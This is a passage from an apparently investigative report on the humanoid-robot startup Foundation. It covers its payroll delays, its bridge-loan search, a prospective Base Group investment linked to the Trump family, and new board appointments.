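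A former executive says the company was slow to pay him well before August. Foundation dismissed its chief robotics engineer, Brandon Shrewsbury, "without cause" in December 2025, six weeks before his first stock options were due to vest. In July 2026 he asked the San Francisco court to send his claim for $100,000 in severance and expenses to arbitration. According to court documents, Foundation's head of people had apologised to him by text in February, saying the payment was "still in his pending approval queue", meaning Pathak's. The delay may not have been caused by a lack of cash, but it suggests that even routine payments needed Pathak's personal approval, which would make him more directly responsible for late ones.

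### The search for a bridge loan

Since at least January 2026, Pathak had been seeking several hundred million dollars from investors willing to value Foundation at $3 billion. CNBC reported that the investors he approached worried about the company's governance, including its one-member board. Their concern is understandable, because a sole director who was able to lend himself company money could do so again.

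After the August loan, Foundation kept looking for short-term money. In November it was in talks with three or four venture firms, including Tribe. Pathak told staff that a new bridge loan would keep the company going until Base Group invested $150 million, perhaps in December or January. On 8 November he wrote to staff that the payroll trouble was "a timing issue, not an existential one".

The two deals depend on each other. A bridge lender expects to be repaid from the larger investment, so it needs to be confident that Base will go ahead. Base had publicly said only that it was considering the idea. The founders' lawsuit makes both deals harder, because a new investor would want to know who owns which shares, how much Foundation might have to pay LeBlanc, and whether Pathak will return the $4.6 million.

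The amount Foundation has raised is uncertain. Reuters, citing the private-investment database PitchBook, gives a total of $11 million from investors including Tribe, Defined and Gaingels. That matches the 2024 round alone. In December, Foundation described Dmitriy Chebotarev, the head of Vosht Capital, as its largest investor. If Tribe really put in the $10 million it reportedly committed in 2024, Chebotarev must have invested more than that, which would bring the total above $20 million. PitchBook has probably missed a later investment.

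### Base Group and the Trump family

Pathak told employees that Base's chairman, Kim Seong-jip, sees humanoids as a solution to labour shortages in the group's businesses. In the emails that Reuters saw, Pathak described "a long-term partnership and not just a financing event". Base would also set up a joint venture with Foundation to supply aluminium for the robots and lithium for their batteries.

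Supplying metal cannot be much of a reason for Base to invest at present. Foundation reportedly built fewer than 200 robots in 2026, which together would weigh only about 16 tonnes even if they were solid aluminium. Base would need to expect production to grow enormously, or want something else from the investment, such as robots for its own sites.

Base was doing business with the Trumps before Foundation existed. In 2017, a Base subsidiary agreed to import wine from the family's vineyard. In 2025, Base paid the Trump Organization $2 million. The payment became public in late June 2026, when President Trump's annual financial disclosure came out. The form listed it as a "nonrefundable development fee" under a letter of intent. Base and the family said it was for a golf course, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted as *Trump paid $2m by South Korean company facing trade investigation*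 (2026). The Trump Organization announced a course in South Korea with Base that August.

The payment drew attention because Base is the lead investor in Korea Aluminium. The US Commerce Department had concluded that a group of South Korean companies was getting around duties on Chinese-made aluminium, and Korea Aluminium challenged the resulting penalties. Kang (2026), in *Base Group faces scrutiny over Trump ties*, reported in August that Democratic senators were looking into the payment. In an open letter, the senators asked whether it was connected to Base's efforts to win tariff relief, and wrote that such a trade of favours would be an "egregious example of Trump Administration corruption".

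The *Times* found no evidence that President Trump or his family intervened with officials for Base or Korea Aluminium, and Base disputes that it broke any trade rules. The golf course announcement supports Base and the family's explanation, though a genuine project fee could still have been meant to win goodwill.

An investment in Foundation would add a new link, because it could rescue a company in which the president's son owns shares. Eric Trump visited Base in Seoul in February 2026, at about the time he became involved with Foundation. Nobody has reported that he introduced the two companies, though he could easily have done so. According to Economy Media, his spokesperson denied that he helps to run Foundation or takes part in its strategic decisions. The denial is surprising because he is the company's chief strategy adviser, and it does not mention fundraising.

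The lower Foundation's valuation, the more control Base would get for its money. At the $3 billion valuation Pathak wanted, $150 million would buy about 5% of the company. If Foundation were worth $300 million after the investment, the same money would buy half. Foundation is in a poor position to insist on $3 billion when it cannot pay its staff, but selling Base half the company could break the SBIR rule on American ownership.

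The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a panel of federal departments led by the Treasury, might also review the deal. It examines some foreign investments in American companies with sensitive technology, and the president can block them. President Trump could then make the final decision on a deal that might save his son's investment.

### The new directors

On 7 December Foundation announced that Chebotarev and Richie Mathews had joined its board. Mathews, an executive at a company called Joy who previously worked in corporate development at Yahoo, will oversee finance and lead the search for a chief financial officer. Foundation also announced three special advisers but named only two. Matt Westbrook is a shareholder who has held leadership roles in defence and rare-earth companies, and Brian Hibbeln spent more than three decades in the Defense Department and the intelligence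 agencies.

The appointments partly address the complaint about a one-member board, since two people can now question a payment before it leaves the company. Chebotarev has a reason to watch the spending because his own money is at stake. But he also announced that the board was "unified in support of" Pathak "with full awareness of the current dispute". The directors who will oversee Foundation's response to LeBlanc's accusations had taken Pathak's side within five days of the lawsuit.

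Mathews said the company also wants to add independent directors. That would help, although Chebotarev and Mathews can already formally outvote Pathak. But Pathak still holds most of the shares, according to CNBC, and a majority shareholder can usually replace directors who oppose him unless other investors have negotiated the right to fill those seats.
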